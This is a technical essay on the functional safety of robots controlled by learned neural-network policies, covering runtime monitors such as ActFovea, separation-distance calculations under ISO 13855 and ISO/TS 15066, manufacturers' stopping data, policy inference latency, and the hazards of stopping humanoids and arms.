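PROFIBUS & PROFINET International points out that PROFIsafe protects against transmission errors but not against errors inside the devices. If a designer put the policy's setpoints into FSoE frames, a dangerous command would still arrive intact and on time.

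Suppose a policy is wiping a table and somebody rests a hand on the table. The next setpoint moves the sponge 4 millimetres towards the hand in 20 milliseconds, a speed of 0.2 metres per second. Every check in the pseudocode passes, because the message is in order, the image is recent, the movement is smooth, the arm follows it exactly, and the next chunk agrees with the last. The chunks agree because the network failed to detect the hand both times.

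Tighter limits would not help, because the same movement is correct when the table is empty. The danger depends on both the command and the scene, so a check needs information about both to detect it.

### ActFovea's comparison of images and motion

*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) presents a check that uses the camera images as well as the policy's commands. It looks for disagreement between what the robot is doing and what its images show, and it doesn't require retraining the policy.

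1. From the joint readings and recent actions, the software calculates where the gripper should appear in each image and how it should move.
2. It estimates the gripper's actual position and movement in the images.
3. It combines the differences, the age of the images and signs of repetition into a risk score between 0 and 1. Fixed rules then identify the likely kind of disturbance.
4. If the disturbance seems recoverable, the software prepares corrected images, runs the policy on one or more of them, and checks the resulting chunks for direction, size and smoothness.
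5. It executes the chosen chunk in full, slows it down, shortens it or holds the arm still. If the images stay frozen, it ends the task.

The team tested ActFovea with π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on 40 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Each figure below is the percentage of 2,000 episodes in which the robot completed its task. The disturbances were a smooth drift added to the actions, images delayed by three frames, and a checked pattern blended into part of the images.

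| Method | No disturbance | Late images | Pattern in images | Action drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 93.0 | 76.2 | 49.3 | 83.1 |
| Limit and smooth every action | 82.2 | 70.2 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Request new chunks more often | 91.7 | 70.7 | 32.4 | 89.9 |
| Hold still when images are old | 93.1 | 0.0 | 48.5 | 84.9 |
| ActFovea | 93.8 | 86.0 | 90.3 | 90.1 |

Requesting chunks more often is much simpler than ActFovea and worked almost as well against drift, but against late images and the pattern it did worse than no protection.

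In another test, the cameras repeated one frame until the episode ended. ActFovea ended all 2,000 episodes in what Yu and colleagues call timely safe failure, taking an average of two small actions after detection. Without the function that holds the arm and ends the task, the robot continued for 259 actions. The simple rule of holding still when images are old counts as "unprotected" in all 2,000 episodes because it never formally ended the task, although it held the arm in 96.55 per cent of its decisions. The contrast with ActFovea therefore looks larger than the difference in movement probably was.

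To remove the blended pattern, ActFovea estimates the pattern and its opacity, then subtracts it from the image, reversing the calculation the researchers used to add it. This works for a semi-transparent overlay, but the result doesn't extend to a thick patch of dirt, which hides the scene completely.

ActFovea is a useful check on a learned policy but not a safety function. It has no performance level, and the paper gives no guaranteed reaction time. Yu and colleagues state that formal guarantees against collisions are outside its scope. Its safe failure may begin with a small reverse movement, which could be the wrong reaction if somebody has reached in behind the gripper. Comparing the images with the robot's motion also gives no grounds for an alarm if the gripper moves exactly as expected towards a hand on the table, because the two agree.

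Zero failures in 2,000 episodes would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in 670, but only for disturbances like the simulated one. That is good evidence for a research prototype but much too weak to rely on for a person's safety.

### Missed faults and needless stops

Every threshold trades needless stops against a slower response to real faults. Suppose one message in a thousand is lost at random and the robot receives 180,000 messages per hour. If a single loss stopped the arm, it would stop 180 times an hour. Requiring two losses in a row would reduce this to about one stop every 5.6 hours, and requiring three would reduce it to one every 5,600 hours. Each additional permitted loss lets a tool moving at 0.5 metres per second travel another centimetre before the stop. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so the engineer should record the actual gaps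 on the finished robot instead of relying on this calculation.

*RobotMonitor/MOVI-C® CONTROLLER communication breaks off repeatedly (timeout)*, a support page from the drive manufacturer SEW-Eurodrive, describes how slow operator panels caused emergency stops. The default timeout was 1.5 seconds, and the company found 4 seconds workable on such panels. The longer timeout stops the interruptions, but a tool moving at 0.25 metres per second can now travel up to 1 metre before the timeout expires, instead of 37.5 centimetres. A faster panel would have solved the problem without increasing that distance.

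The reaction should depend on which check failed. After one lost message, it is reasonable for the robot to continue briefly at the same speed. When two chunks disagree, slowing down gives the policy time to process another image. An invalid number or an image past its age limit justifies a stop, unless stopping would endanger someone.

Commanding a fast-moving arm to hold its current position makes it brake suddenly. The ros2_control framework therefore has an option to slow each joint smoothly when a trajectory is cancelled. Repeating the last command makes the arm stand still if the command specifies a position, but keeps it moving if the command specifies a speed.

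The rules for restarting deserve as much care as those for stopping. After a PROFIsafe communication error, a person usually has to acknowledge the fault before the machine resumes. Franka's interface, by contrast, lets a program clear many errors and resume without human acknowledgment. A program that does this after every stop can keep sending the same faulty command.

### What credit each check can earn

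A check's value in a safety assessment depends largely on where it runs. Timeouts, counters, range checks and comparisons with measured positions are simple calculations with clear right answers. A certified controller that receives the setpoints can perform them, and an assessor can rate a function such as "the arm stops if no valid setpoint arrives for 60 milliseconds". The rating covers only that reaction, not whether valid setpoints are harmless.

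The image's age is harder to certify because the time stamp comes from the policy's computer. A certified controller could send out a number that changes every few milliseconds, and the policy's computer would store it with each image and return it with the resulting commands. The controller could then recognize an old image by its old number. This would detect a hung GPU, but a software bug could still attach a new number to an old command, so the assessor could credit the check only for the faults it has been shown to detect.

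The same checks have no performance level when they run in ordinary software, however well they work. They can still make protective stops rarer and prevent damage to the robot. If a designer claims that they make dangerous commands less frequent, IEC 61508 does not allow the claimed rate for an uncertified control system to be lower than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.

One robot can contain both certified and uncertified checks. TÜV SÜD tested the Franka Research 3 against ISO 13849-1 for Category 3 and PL d (*Certificate No. Z10 117181 0001 Rev. 03*). But Franka states that the research interface's collision monitoring, including for self-collisions, conforms to no safety standard. The interface cannot run while the certified limits on speed or position are active, so Franka Robotics' *Troubleshooting* advises users to disable or remove any safety rule that blocks the interface's commands.

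## Reaction time and stopping distance

A protective stop helps only if the robot comes to rest before anyone reaches it. The fourth premise, that the certified controller acts in time, therefore depends on how far away a person is when the safeguard detects them. While the controller reacts and the arm brakes, the person and the robot can keep moving towards each other, so the gap at detection has to be larger than the total distance they can cover in that time.

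### The protective chain and the policy's chain

A robot with a learned policy can respond to a person through two chains. In the protective chain, a scanner or light curtain signals the certified controller, which applies the brakes. In the policy's chain, the network uses camera images to produce an action chunk, which might move the arm around the person.

If the protective chain is independent of the policy, a designer can calculate the distance from that chain alone. Even if the policy took ten seconds per inference, the light curtain could stay where it is. But if the scanner's signal passes through the policy's computer, or the arm slows down only when the policy sends a new command, the calculation must also include the policy's delays.

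### The distance to a fixed safeguard

ISO 13855 governs how far from a hazard designers have to place light curtains, scanners, pressure mats and similar devices. ISO published the current edition in November 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the new formula:

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

- S is the separation distance in millimetres between the point of detection and the hazard zone. It may not be less than 100.
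- K is the speed of approach: 1,600 millimetres per second for walking and 2,000 for a reaching hand or arm.
- T is the overall response time in seconds, from detection until the machine has stopped or is otherwise safe.
- D_DS is the distance a body part can get past the device before the device responds, such as fingers slipping between two light beams.
- Z is a supplement for the particular application, for example for measurement error or brakes that weaken with age.

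If the higher value of K gives a distance above 500 millimetres, the designer may recalculate with a K of 1,600, but the resulting distance must then be at least 500 millimetres.

Designers can calculate T by adding the response time of the safety devices, the time the machine takes to stop, and a tolerance. They can also measure T, in which case they take the highest of ten values. A median is not enough, although research papers often report one. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), for instance, reports a median time of 0.22 seconds from detected contact to standstill for a UR10e with a touch-sensitive skin, so half of the robot's stops took at least that long.

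The standard covers people aged 14 and over who are walking or reaching, but not running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 4 metres per second travels 3 metres during the 0.75-second response time in the example below.

### A budget for one arm

Suppose a light curtain guards a Franka Research 3. Franka Robotics' *Hardware Manual Franka Research 3* lists the longest stopping times and angles for the first four joints. In a category 0 stop, joint 1, which turns the whole arm about its base, takes up to 0.655 seconds to stop and turns up to 0.674 radians (about 39 degrees) before it does.

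The light curtain in this example can detect objects 30 millimetres wide. For such a device, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the reach allowance as 8 × (d − 14), where d is the detectable width in millimetres. The allowance here is therefore 128 millimetres. The other entries, except the arm's stopping time, are plausible assumptions.

| Item | Time | Distance |
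|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | 0.020 s | 32 mm |
| Safety controller | 0.030 s | 48 mm |
| Arm, joint 1 | 0.655 s | 1,048 mm |
| Tolerance | 0.045 s | 72 mm |
| Reach through the curtain (D_DS) | | 128 mm |
| Supplement (Z) | | 50 mm |
| Total | 0.750 s | 1,378 mm |

The curtain must be 1.38 metres from the farthest point the arm can reach. The arm's own stopping time accounts for three quarters of this distance, so a curtain that responds twice as fast would shorten it by only 16 millimetres.

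The result also depends on the type of stop. In a category 1 stop, joint 3 of the same arm takes up to 0.794 seconds, which adds 22 centimetres. A designer who looked only at joint 1 would miss this. For category 2, the manual repeats the category 0 values, although the two stops work differently. This may be a copying error or a cautious simplification, and either is a good reason to measure the finished robot.

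### When the robot moves towards the person

The budget is based on the arm's farthest reach, so it holds wherever the arm is when someone breaks the beam. This wastes floor space if the arm is working on the other side of its cell. In speed and separation monitoring, a sensor instead measures the distance from the person to the arm's current position, and the robot slows or stops when that distance becomes too small. According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218-2 adopted this method from ISO/TS 15066.

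The calculation now has to include the robot's own movement. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes: v_h × (T_r + T_s).
- S_r is the distance the robot covers before braking starts: v_r × T_r.
- S_s is the robot's braking distance.
- C is the distance a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it.
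- Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the person's and the robot's positions.

For the Franka arm, the reaction time T_r is 0.095 seconds and the stopping time T_s is 0.655 seconds. The arm turns 0.674 radians while braking, which moves the gripper 0.58 metres at the arm's full reach of 0.855 metres. If the arm brakes at a constant rate, the gripper's initial speed is 1.76 metres per second, so it travels another 0.17 metres before braking begins. The robot's movement therefore adds 0.74 metres to the required distance, raising it from 1.38 to 2.12 metres. A scanner at ankle height doesn't detect a person's outstretched arm, so the intrusion distance C would have to be about 0.85 metres instead of 0.128, which would raise the total to 2.84 metres.

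ISO 13855 now has a version for moving hazards as well. It adds a term S_M, which Pilz gives as

S_M = v₀T − (d/2)t_m² + (a/2)t_SRP/CS²

Here v₀ is the hazard's speed at detection, d its deceleration, t_m its braking time, a its possible acceleration and t_SRP/CS the response time of the safety control system. With a = 0, the formula gives the same 0.74 metres. But an arm controlled by a learned policy may be accelerating when someone appears. It then also starts braking from a higher speed, which adds a × t_SRP/CS × t_m to the distance. The formula as Pilz prints it omits this term, which is 12 centimetres in this example if a is 2 metres per second squared.

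The assumed walking speed has a large effect on the required separation distance and is easy to set too low. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 0.8 metres per second for people around a UR5 because the workspace is small. With a reaction time of 0.08 seconds and a stopping time of 0.15 seconds, the person's movement adds 18 centimetres to the distance. At normal walking speed it would add 37 centimetres.

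Real systems adjust the robot's speed to a person's distance in different ways. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an inner and an outer field. The robot runs at full speed while both are clear, slows in proportion as a person crosses the outer field, and stops when the person enters the inner one. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a system that surrounds each part of the arm with a sphere, which grows as the robot speeds up. The system's interventions lengthened production time by 11 per cent. The software recalculates the spheres every 0.1 seconds, during which a walking person covers 16 centimetres, so the reaction time has to include that interval.

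A separation distance between robot and person that was sufficient at installation can later become too short. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), reaction time rises by 60 milliseconds, braking weakens to 1.2 metres per second squared and position uncertainty grows by 10 centimetres. The required distance rises from 1.90 to 2.86 metres. Weaker braking causes 70 centimetres of the increase, and the slower reaction causes only 16 centimetres. A robot 2 metres from a person would meet the original requirement but be 86 centimetres too close under the new one.

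### Payload, reach and speed

A simple model shows why stopping data vary so much. Suppose a joint turning at speed ω carries a load m at distance r from its axis and brakes with torque τ. The load's inertia is mr², so the joint slows at a rate of τ/(mr²), and the load travels

distance = mr³ω² / (2τ)

Doubling the payload doubles the braking distance. Doubling the joint's speed quadruples it, and doubling the reach at the same joint speed multiplies it by eight. If the tool's speed stays the same, doubling the reach only doubles the distance. A real arm's own mass reduces the effect of the payload, and gravity can help or hinder the braking.

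Manufacturers publish tests for individual joints. The table covers the base joint at maximum speed, reach and load. It combines the Franka data with ABB's *Product specification* documents for three robots: the IRB 14050 (2020), a small collaborative arm; the IRB 1200 (2021), a small industrial robot; and the IRB 760 (2021), which lifts 450 kilograms. The last two columns are calculated from the published angles and times, the arms' nominal reach and a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second.

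| Robot and stop category | Angle | Time | Tool travel | Person's travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRB 14050, category 0 | 23° | 0.37 s | 0.22 m | 0.59 m |
| Franka Research 3, category 0 | 39° | 0.655 s | 0.58 m | 1.05 m |
| IRB 1200 (0.9 m), category 0 | 36° | 0.24 s | 0.57 m | 0.38 m |
| IRB 1200 (0.9 m), category 1 | 75° | 0.41 s | 1.18 m | 0.66 m |
| IRB 760 (3.2 m), category 0 | 33° | 0.75 s | 1.84 m | 1.20 m |
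| IRB 760 (3.2 m), category 1 | 54° | 1.19 s | 3.03 m | 1.90 m |

The lightweight Franka arm takes more than twice as long to stop as the IRB 1200 in the same stop category, so a robot built for work near people does not necessarily stop quickly. Both industrial robots take much longer to stop when they brake under power than when power is cut. However, ABB's *Product specification* for the CRB 1300 notes that category 0, which cuts power immediately, can be the worse case, depending on load, speed, wear and other conditions. It also warns that stops can take longer when several joints move at once, as they normally do under a learned policy.

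Yaskawa's *MH24 Operating And Maintenance Manual* gives mean values for category 0 stops, so the designer has to add a margin for stops that take longer than average.

Manufacturers often publish separate stopping data for 33, 66 and 100 per cent of maximum reach and load. Universal Robots' *UR10e User Manual* (2021), for example, has separate charts for three payloads at the base and shoulder joints. An engineer who has programmed an arm to move light parts close to its base can use the lower values. A learned policy might extend the arm fully or pick up the heaviest object within reach, so the designer has to use the 100 per cent values or set certified limits that rule out such movements.

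Factory settings vary widely on certified controllers that also limit stopping time and distance. According to Svarny and colleagues, the UR10e's second most restrictive preset allows 0.3 seconds and 0.3 metres to stop, while the least restrictive allows 1 second and 2 metres. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.48 metres in the shorter time and 1.6 metres in the longer, so choosing the wrong preset can put a light curtain more than a metre too close to the robot.

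### The policy as part of the protective chain

Now suppose a designer leaves out the scanner and relies on the policy to notice people through its cameras. Inference takes 150 milliseconds, and the robot commits to 500 milliseconds of commands from each chunk. A person who steps into view just after the camera has taken an image can remain unnoticed until the robot has finished those commands and a new inference has produced a response. At 1.6 metres per second,

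1.6 × (0.150 + 0.500) = 1.04 metres

The distance in the light curtain example would grow from 1.38 to 2.42 metres, even if the policy recognised every person. If the robot can move towards the person at 1 metre per second, its movement adds another 0.65 metres.

These figures are for asynchronous inference, in which the GPU computes the next chunk while the arm is still executing the current one. In synchronous inference, the robot finishes its commands, takes an image and stands still until the next chunk arrives. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, calculated how long each method takes to react to a sudden event. Because the event can occur at any moment between two images, the reaction time is equally likely to fall anywhere between a shortest and a longest value.

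If I is the inference time and E the time the robot spends executing commands from one chunk, the reaction times are:

| Method | Shortest | Average | Longest | Longest with I = 150 ms, E = 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | I | 1.5I + 0.5E | 2I + E | 800 ms |
| Asynchronous | I | I + 0.5E | I + E | 650 ms |

Asynchronous inference removes the pauses but shortens the average reaction time in this example only from 475 to 400 milliseconds. The arm moves continuously but may still be following a plan based on an old image. A safety distance has to use the longest reaction time, because a person may appear just after the camera takes a picture.

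### Making the first action arrive sooner

Lu and colleagues also developed a way to shorten the reaction time. After processing the images and the instruction, policies such as π0.5 refine a whole chunk of actions in about ten steps, and the robot normally receives nothing until the last step is complete. *FASTER* finishes the first action in a single step and sends it immediately, then uses more steps for the later actions. The inference program can also stop once it has finished the actions the robot will execute. The policy needs fine-tuning for the new schedule, but its architecture stays the same.

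The team measured two policies on two GPUs, a powerful RTX 4090 and a cheaper RTX 4060, running at 30 commands per second and replanning as often as each computer could sustain. "First action" is the time from sending an image until an action arrives. The longest reaction time is calculated from their formula.

| Policy and GPU | First action, asynchronous | Longest reaction | First action, *FASTER* | Longest reaction |
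|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, RTX 4090 | 80 ms | 180 ms | 62 ms | 162 ms |
| π0.5, RTX 4060 | 303 ms | 637 ms | 239 ms | 505 ms |
| X-VLA, RTX 4090 | 114 ms | 247 ms | 45 ms | 112 ms |
| X-VLA, RTX 4060 | 400 ms | 800 ms | 129 ms | 329 ms |

The advertised tenfold speedup applies to the refinement steps for the first action. For π0.5, each step takes only about 2 milliseconds on the RTX 4090. Most of the delay comes from processing the images and the instruction, so the first action arrives only 1.3 times faster. X-VLA spends more time on refinement, so its first action speeds up much more.

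Because reaction times vary, the faster method doesn't always respond first. Lu and colleagues calculate that, with π0.5 on the RTX 4090, *FASTER* has a 66 per cent chance of responding to a randomly timed event sooner than ordinary asynchronous inference.

The *FASTER* paper also describes training π0.5 to play table tennis from about 14 minutes of demonstrations. The synchronous version could not respond to incoming balls, while *FASTER* scored highest on both GPUs. This is convincing evidence of a faster response in a task the policy had learned, but it does not show that the policy would withdraw the racket if someone reached across the table.

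### Why smooth motion is not fast reaction

When a new chunk arrives, the arm may be some distance from where the chunk begins, and switching abruptly makes the arm jerk. Real-time chunking (RTC) avoids this by steering the new chunk towards the part of the old one that overlaps with it. The robot still executes commands from the old chunk while it waits for the new one, so RTC has the same kind of reaction delay as ordinary asynchronous inference, and its extra calculation can lengthen that delay.

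Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, compared such methods with π0.5 on a Franka Panda arm. With a remote A100 (a data-centre GPU), the first action took 261 to 296 milliseconds in the synchronous version, 322 to 339 with RTC and 96 to 108 with *FASTER*. In another task, asynchronous π0.5 on an RTX 5090 took 143 to 145 milliseconds.

Lu and colleagues measured 80 milliseconds for the same model on an RTX 4090, which is older than the RTX 5090. The GPU alone is therefore a poor guide to latency, which also depends on the software, the network connection, the number of cameras and the length of the chunk. A designer has to measure latency on the finished robot.

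When the arm had to pick a cube from a moving conveyor belt, RTC did as well as *FASTER* despite having a longer delay. The best method, ABPolicy, joins successive chunks into a smooth curve. Replanning more often didn't always help either. One version of the policy barely moved at the start of each chunk, so frequent replanning made it repeatedly start slowly. These comparisons used only 15 to 20 trials per setting and measured success at catching objects. A smooth trajectory can improve that success without making the robot respond any sooner to a person.

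### Running a policy faster than its demonstrations

People who demonstrate a task by remote control usually move slowly and carefully, and a policy trained on their movements is slow too. Developers therefore try to run the finished policy faster. Chen (2026), in *Same Path, Less Time*, a paper from November, presents a method called Path-preserving Time Scaling (PTS) that does this without retraining. It works as follows:

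1. The robot keeps moving while the GPU computes the next chunk in a single refinement step.
2. When the chunk arrives, the software skips the part that the robot has already covered during inference.
3. It combines the planned movements into larger steps, so that the arm follows the same path in less time.
4. It returns to normal speed while the gripper opens or closes, because the fingers take just as long as before.

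Chen tested PTS in simulation, with delays based on measured inference times. For π0.5, ordinary inference took about 150 milliseconds, and a robot that waits for each chunk would pause for three control steps after every eight. PTS ran π0.5 at up to 1.5 times normal speed and SmolVLA at up to twice normal speed. It completed 33 per cent more tasks per unit of time with π0.5, and 104 per cent more with SmolVLA, than the best alternative that a real robot could use. The success rate stayed at 95 per cent for π0.5 and rose for SmolVLA.

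When π0.5 ran at double speed, its success rate on one group of tasks fell to 83 per cent, and the failed attempts lost more time than the faster movements saved. With moving targets, PTS did about as well overall as asynchronous inference at normal speed.

Faster execution can also help a real robot keep up with its surroundings. Li and colleagues took commands recorded at 20 per second and played them at 30. ABPolicy's success rate on their fastest conveyor belt rose from 13 to 93 per cent. When the robot plays a chunk of planned steps faster, it finishes sooner and acts on a newer image. In PTS, eight planned steps take 0.4 seconds at normal speed and 0.27 seconds at 1.5 times that speed.

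The stopping distance grows at the same time. The table shows a gripper that normally moves at 0.5 metres per second, on an arm that reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The energy is for an effective mass of 15 kilograms, the value for an empty UR10e. The required separation excludes allowances for reach and uncertainty.

| Playback speed | Tool speed | Braking time | Robot's travel, including reaction | Kinetic energy | Required separation |
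|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.50 m/s | 0.25 s | 0.11 m | 1.9 J | 0.67 m |
| 1.5× | 0.75 m/s | 0.375 s | 0.22 m | 4.2 J | 0.98 m |
| 2× | 1.00 m/s | 0.50 s | 0.35 m | 7.5 J | 1.31 m |

Braking time grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance and kinetic energy grow with its square. If a policy moves the robot faster than the speed used to place the light curtain, an engineer has to recalculate the curtain's position, even if the robot's path is unchanged. Where the robot may touch people, it must also stay within the permitted contact speed, even if the policy could complete the task faster.

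A certified limit on stopping time can also cancel part of the speedup. If the arm must be able to stop within 0.3 seconds while braking at 2 m/s², it may move at no more than 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 metres per second, or 1.2 times normal speed. If the policy commands a higher speed, the arm slows down or stops. PTS tracks its place in the plan by counting commanded movements, so if the arm has moved less than commanded, PTS may skip part of the next chunk that the arm still needs to execute.

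### Whether a quicker policy is a safer one

A robot with a quicker policy will probably touch people less often. If a hand appears beside the cup, a robot that responds after 160 milliseconds has a better chance of avoiding it than one that needs 640. A faster response matters most for robots that work within arm's reach of people, because they keep no separation distance and the certified limits only make contact less harmful. In a cell with a scanner, a policy that slows the robot early can also prevent many protective stops.

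None of this shortens the certified distance, which has to be sufficient even if the policy doesn't react at all. Reducing inference time from 150 to 50 milliseconds leaves every term in the light curtain example unchanged. If the developer uses the quicker policy to run the robot faster, the required distance increases.

The policy's reaction could count toward safety only if the policy became part of the safety function, with evidence for its longest response time and how reliably it detects people. Lu and colleagues report 80.0 milliseconds with a variation of 1.6, but only for a GPU that is working normally. A watchdog could set a firm upper limit by stopping the arm when an action is late.

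In some robots, stopping time unavoidably depends on a learned policy. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a humanoid behind a light curtain. The robot's stopping time depends on the policy that keeps it balanced and on where it is in its stride when the stop signal arrives. The robot can also walk towards the curtain, so the distance calculation has to add its speed to the person's. The designers restrict its route and speed and use the longest stopping time they have measured, but they describe the resulting distance as bounded, not certified. Retraining the balancing policy could change how the robot stops, so its stopping time would have to be measured again.

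## When stopping the robot causes harm

Stopping a robot can injure someone even if it stops in time. The fifth premise of the safety argument is that the certified controller's response is itself safe, and on most robots that response is to stop moving.

Standing still is a good safe state for an arm bolted to the floor with an empty gripper and nobody within reach. The arm needs no computer, sensor or electricity to stay still, because springs close its brakes when the current stops. Pressing the stop button, a program crash and a power cut all leave the arm in the same harmless state, and an unnecessary stop only wastes time.

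Stopping a working robot usually interrupts a task. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) warns that physical actions are not atomic. In computing, an atomic operation either finishes or changes nothing, but a robot that stops halfway through pouring from a kettle leaves the kettle tilted.

| Situation | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand trapped between gripper and table | Brakes lock and the pressure stays | Pressure stays | Motors hold the arm and the pressure stays | Back off a little, then stop |
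| Heavy load in a powered gripper | Load may fall while the arm is moving | Load may fall once the arm has stopped | Gripper holds while the power lasts | A gripper that locks without power |
| Vertical axis | Axis sags until the brake grips | No sag if the brake closes first | No sag while the power lasts | Category 1 with a counterweight or spring |
| Two arms holding one object | Arms brake differently and strain the object | Arms can brake together if linked | Arms keep their grip and any strain | A common braking curve, then set the object down |
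| Tool that cuts or heats | Tool may keep running in one spot | Same | Same | A separate safety function for the tool |
| Walking robot | Robot falls | Robot can sit before losing power | Robot has to keep balancing | Sit down, then cut power |

A designer can choose the category for a stop command but not for a power failure, which normally amounts to a category 0 stop. The robot therefore has to be tolerably safe during a category 0 stop, whatever category the designer chooses for stop commands.

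### Freeing a trapped hand

In the collision model of ISO/TS 15066, a clamping force at the limit of 140 newtons compresses a hand by 1.9 millimetres. If the arm moves another 2 millimetres while braking, the force rises to 290 newtons. None of the three stop categories then reduces the force, because they all keep the arm where it is.

If a robot arm traps someone's hand, backing off by a few millimetres would release it. Universal Robots' arms can retreat this way, but the function is not safety-rated, and if it fails, the certified controller stops the arm with the hand still trapped. A retreat can also trap someone behind the gripper. The arm should therefore reverse slowly along the last few centimetres of its path, with certified limits on distance, speed and force, and the learned policy should not be involved.

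After a category 0 stop, the arm has no power to retreat, so someone has to move it by hand. Opening a brake can make things worse. The moving parts of a UR10e weigh about 30 kilograms. If the arm is stretched out horizontally and its shoulder brake opens, a hand under the gripper carries roughly half that weight, or about 147 newtons, even when the gripper is empty. A helper needs to support the arm before anyone opens the brake. The brake release also has to be within quick reach of a person with one trapped hand, or of a colleague.

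### Loads, vertical axes and running tools

Braking can shake a load loose even if the gripper keeps its power. Suppose two fingers hold an object of mass m by friction, and the arm brakes horizontally at a rate a, parallel to the finger surfaces. With a friction coefficient μ, each finger has to press with a force of

F = m√(g² + a²) / (2μ)

Holding a 5-kilogram object at rest with a friction coefficient of 0.5 takes a grip force of 49 newtons. ABB's stopping data for the IRB 1200 imply an average deceleration of about 20 metres per second squared in a category 0 stop, which raises the required force to 111 newtons. The gentler category 1 stop requires about 85 newtons. A grip of 75 newtons, about 50% more than the object needs at rest, would let it slip in either stop. An object that slips out at 1 metre per second from a height of 1 metre travels 45 centimetres horizontally before it lands.

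A vertical axis can drop if the motor loses torque before the brake grips. If the brake takes 0.1 seconds to close and nothing else slows the axis, it falls 4.9 centimetres. Friction in the gears reduces the drop, but even a 2-millimetre drop would add 150 newtons to the force on a hand trapped underneath. In a category 1 stop, the controller can close the brake first and cut the power once the brake holds. A counterweight or spring also helps in a power cut.

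Two arms carrying one panel have to stop together. If both move at 0.5 metres per second and one takes 0.1 seconds to brake while the other takes 0.2, the distance between their grippers changes by 2.5 centimetres. A stiff panel will bend or slip out. A shared stop signal doesn't solve this by itself, because each arm brakes at its own rate. The motion controllers have to follow a common braking curve, and a category 0 stop rules this out by cutting motor power immediately. After the stop, one arm can hold its position while the other yields to relieve the strain.

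A tool that keeps running after the arm stops can do more damage than it did while the arm was moving. A 1,500-watt heat gun moving at 10 millimetres per second puts 150 joules into each millimetre of its path. If the arm stops and the gun runs for another two seconds, 3,000 joules go into one spot. With a saw, the right order of steps depends on why the robot is stopping. If a hand is near the blade, the blade has to stop first. If the network has only lost a message, withdrawing the blade from the workpiece while it is still running keeps it from jamming.

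### Robots that fall when the power goes

Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that cutting power usually makes a fixed arm safe but makes a humanoid fall, and that the fall may be more dangerous than the original hazard. FORT Robotics, which wrote the article, sells safety equipment for such robots, but the physics supports the argument. A robot 1.8 metres tall that weighs 68 kilograms and tips over like a rigid pole releases about 600 joules, and its head hits the floor at 7.3 metres per second. A UR10e arm with no load, moving at 1 metre per second, has about 7.5 joules of kinetic energy. Folding the humanoid's knees would soften the fall, but people nearby would still have to stay more than a body length away.

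Some legged robots can lower themselves without balance control. On Rainbow Robotics' four-legged RBQ, the emergency stop puts all joints into a damped mode in which they resist movement but accept no commands. The company's *Emergency Stop and Recovery Procedures* warns that the robot may lose its posture and settle to the ground. This is reasonable for a low, four-legged robot, but a tall robot on two feet is more likely to topple sideways.

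### Agility Robotics' experience with Digit

The history of the humanoid Digit shows how hard it is to find a good stop for a walking robot. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes four stages:

1. By the third generation of Digit, a remote emergency stop was the only functional safety measure, so a person had to notice the danger and react.
2. Agility added an external safety controller that communicated with the robot. If communication failed, Digit could fall over, a risk the company had not previously accounted for.
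3. Agility put a safety controller on board, which could intervene if the main control system had a bug or made a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, which works after a loss of communication too, and a control pendant for the customer's staff.
4. Agility still judged that this could not guarantee the safety of people nearby, so every Digit in the field works behind physical barriers.

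In a category 1 stop, Digit's motors stay powered until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

The second stage is the most instructive because the external controller was well separated from the robot's main computer, with no shared circuit boards and no dependence on the robot's software. But this separation required a communication link, which added a new part that could fail. Stopping when the signal disappears is a sound rule for a bolted-down arm, but it could make Digit fall. Ignoring the lost signal would have left the robot without protection.

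Even a fairly reliable link would cause too many falls. If each of 500 robots lost its link once a week and fell every time, there would be about 71 falls a day.

A PFH value does not include falls caused by unnecessary stops, because those stops are classed as safe. On a two-legged robot, an unnecessary power cut is dangerous, and adding a second channel makes it more frequent. If each of two channels can cut the power, and each does so by mistake once in 100,000 hours, the robot falls once in 50,000 hours. A fleet of 500 working around the clock would have one such fall about every four days. The designer has to calculate this rate separately and add it to the risk.

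Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 and intends it to work near people without barriers. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that the robot can move out of the way, stop or sit down, depending on the human presence its AI detects. It is due to ship in 2027 with a handheld stop device and other external safety equipment from FORT Robotics, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*. Digit will therefore have external links again, and its onboard controller must bring the robot to a controlled stop if any of them is lost.

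### A controlled stop that depends on a neural network

A walking robot has to keep its balance until it sits, and its balance controller is often a neural network. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes one for Digit with fewer than a million parameters, trained entirely in simulation. Learning is attractive here because engineers can't easily model a loss of footing. In The Robot Report, Agility explains that Digit might not be able to distinguish being pushed from its feet slipping.

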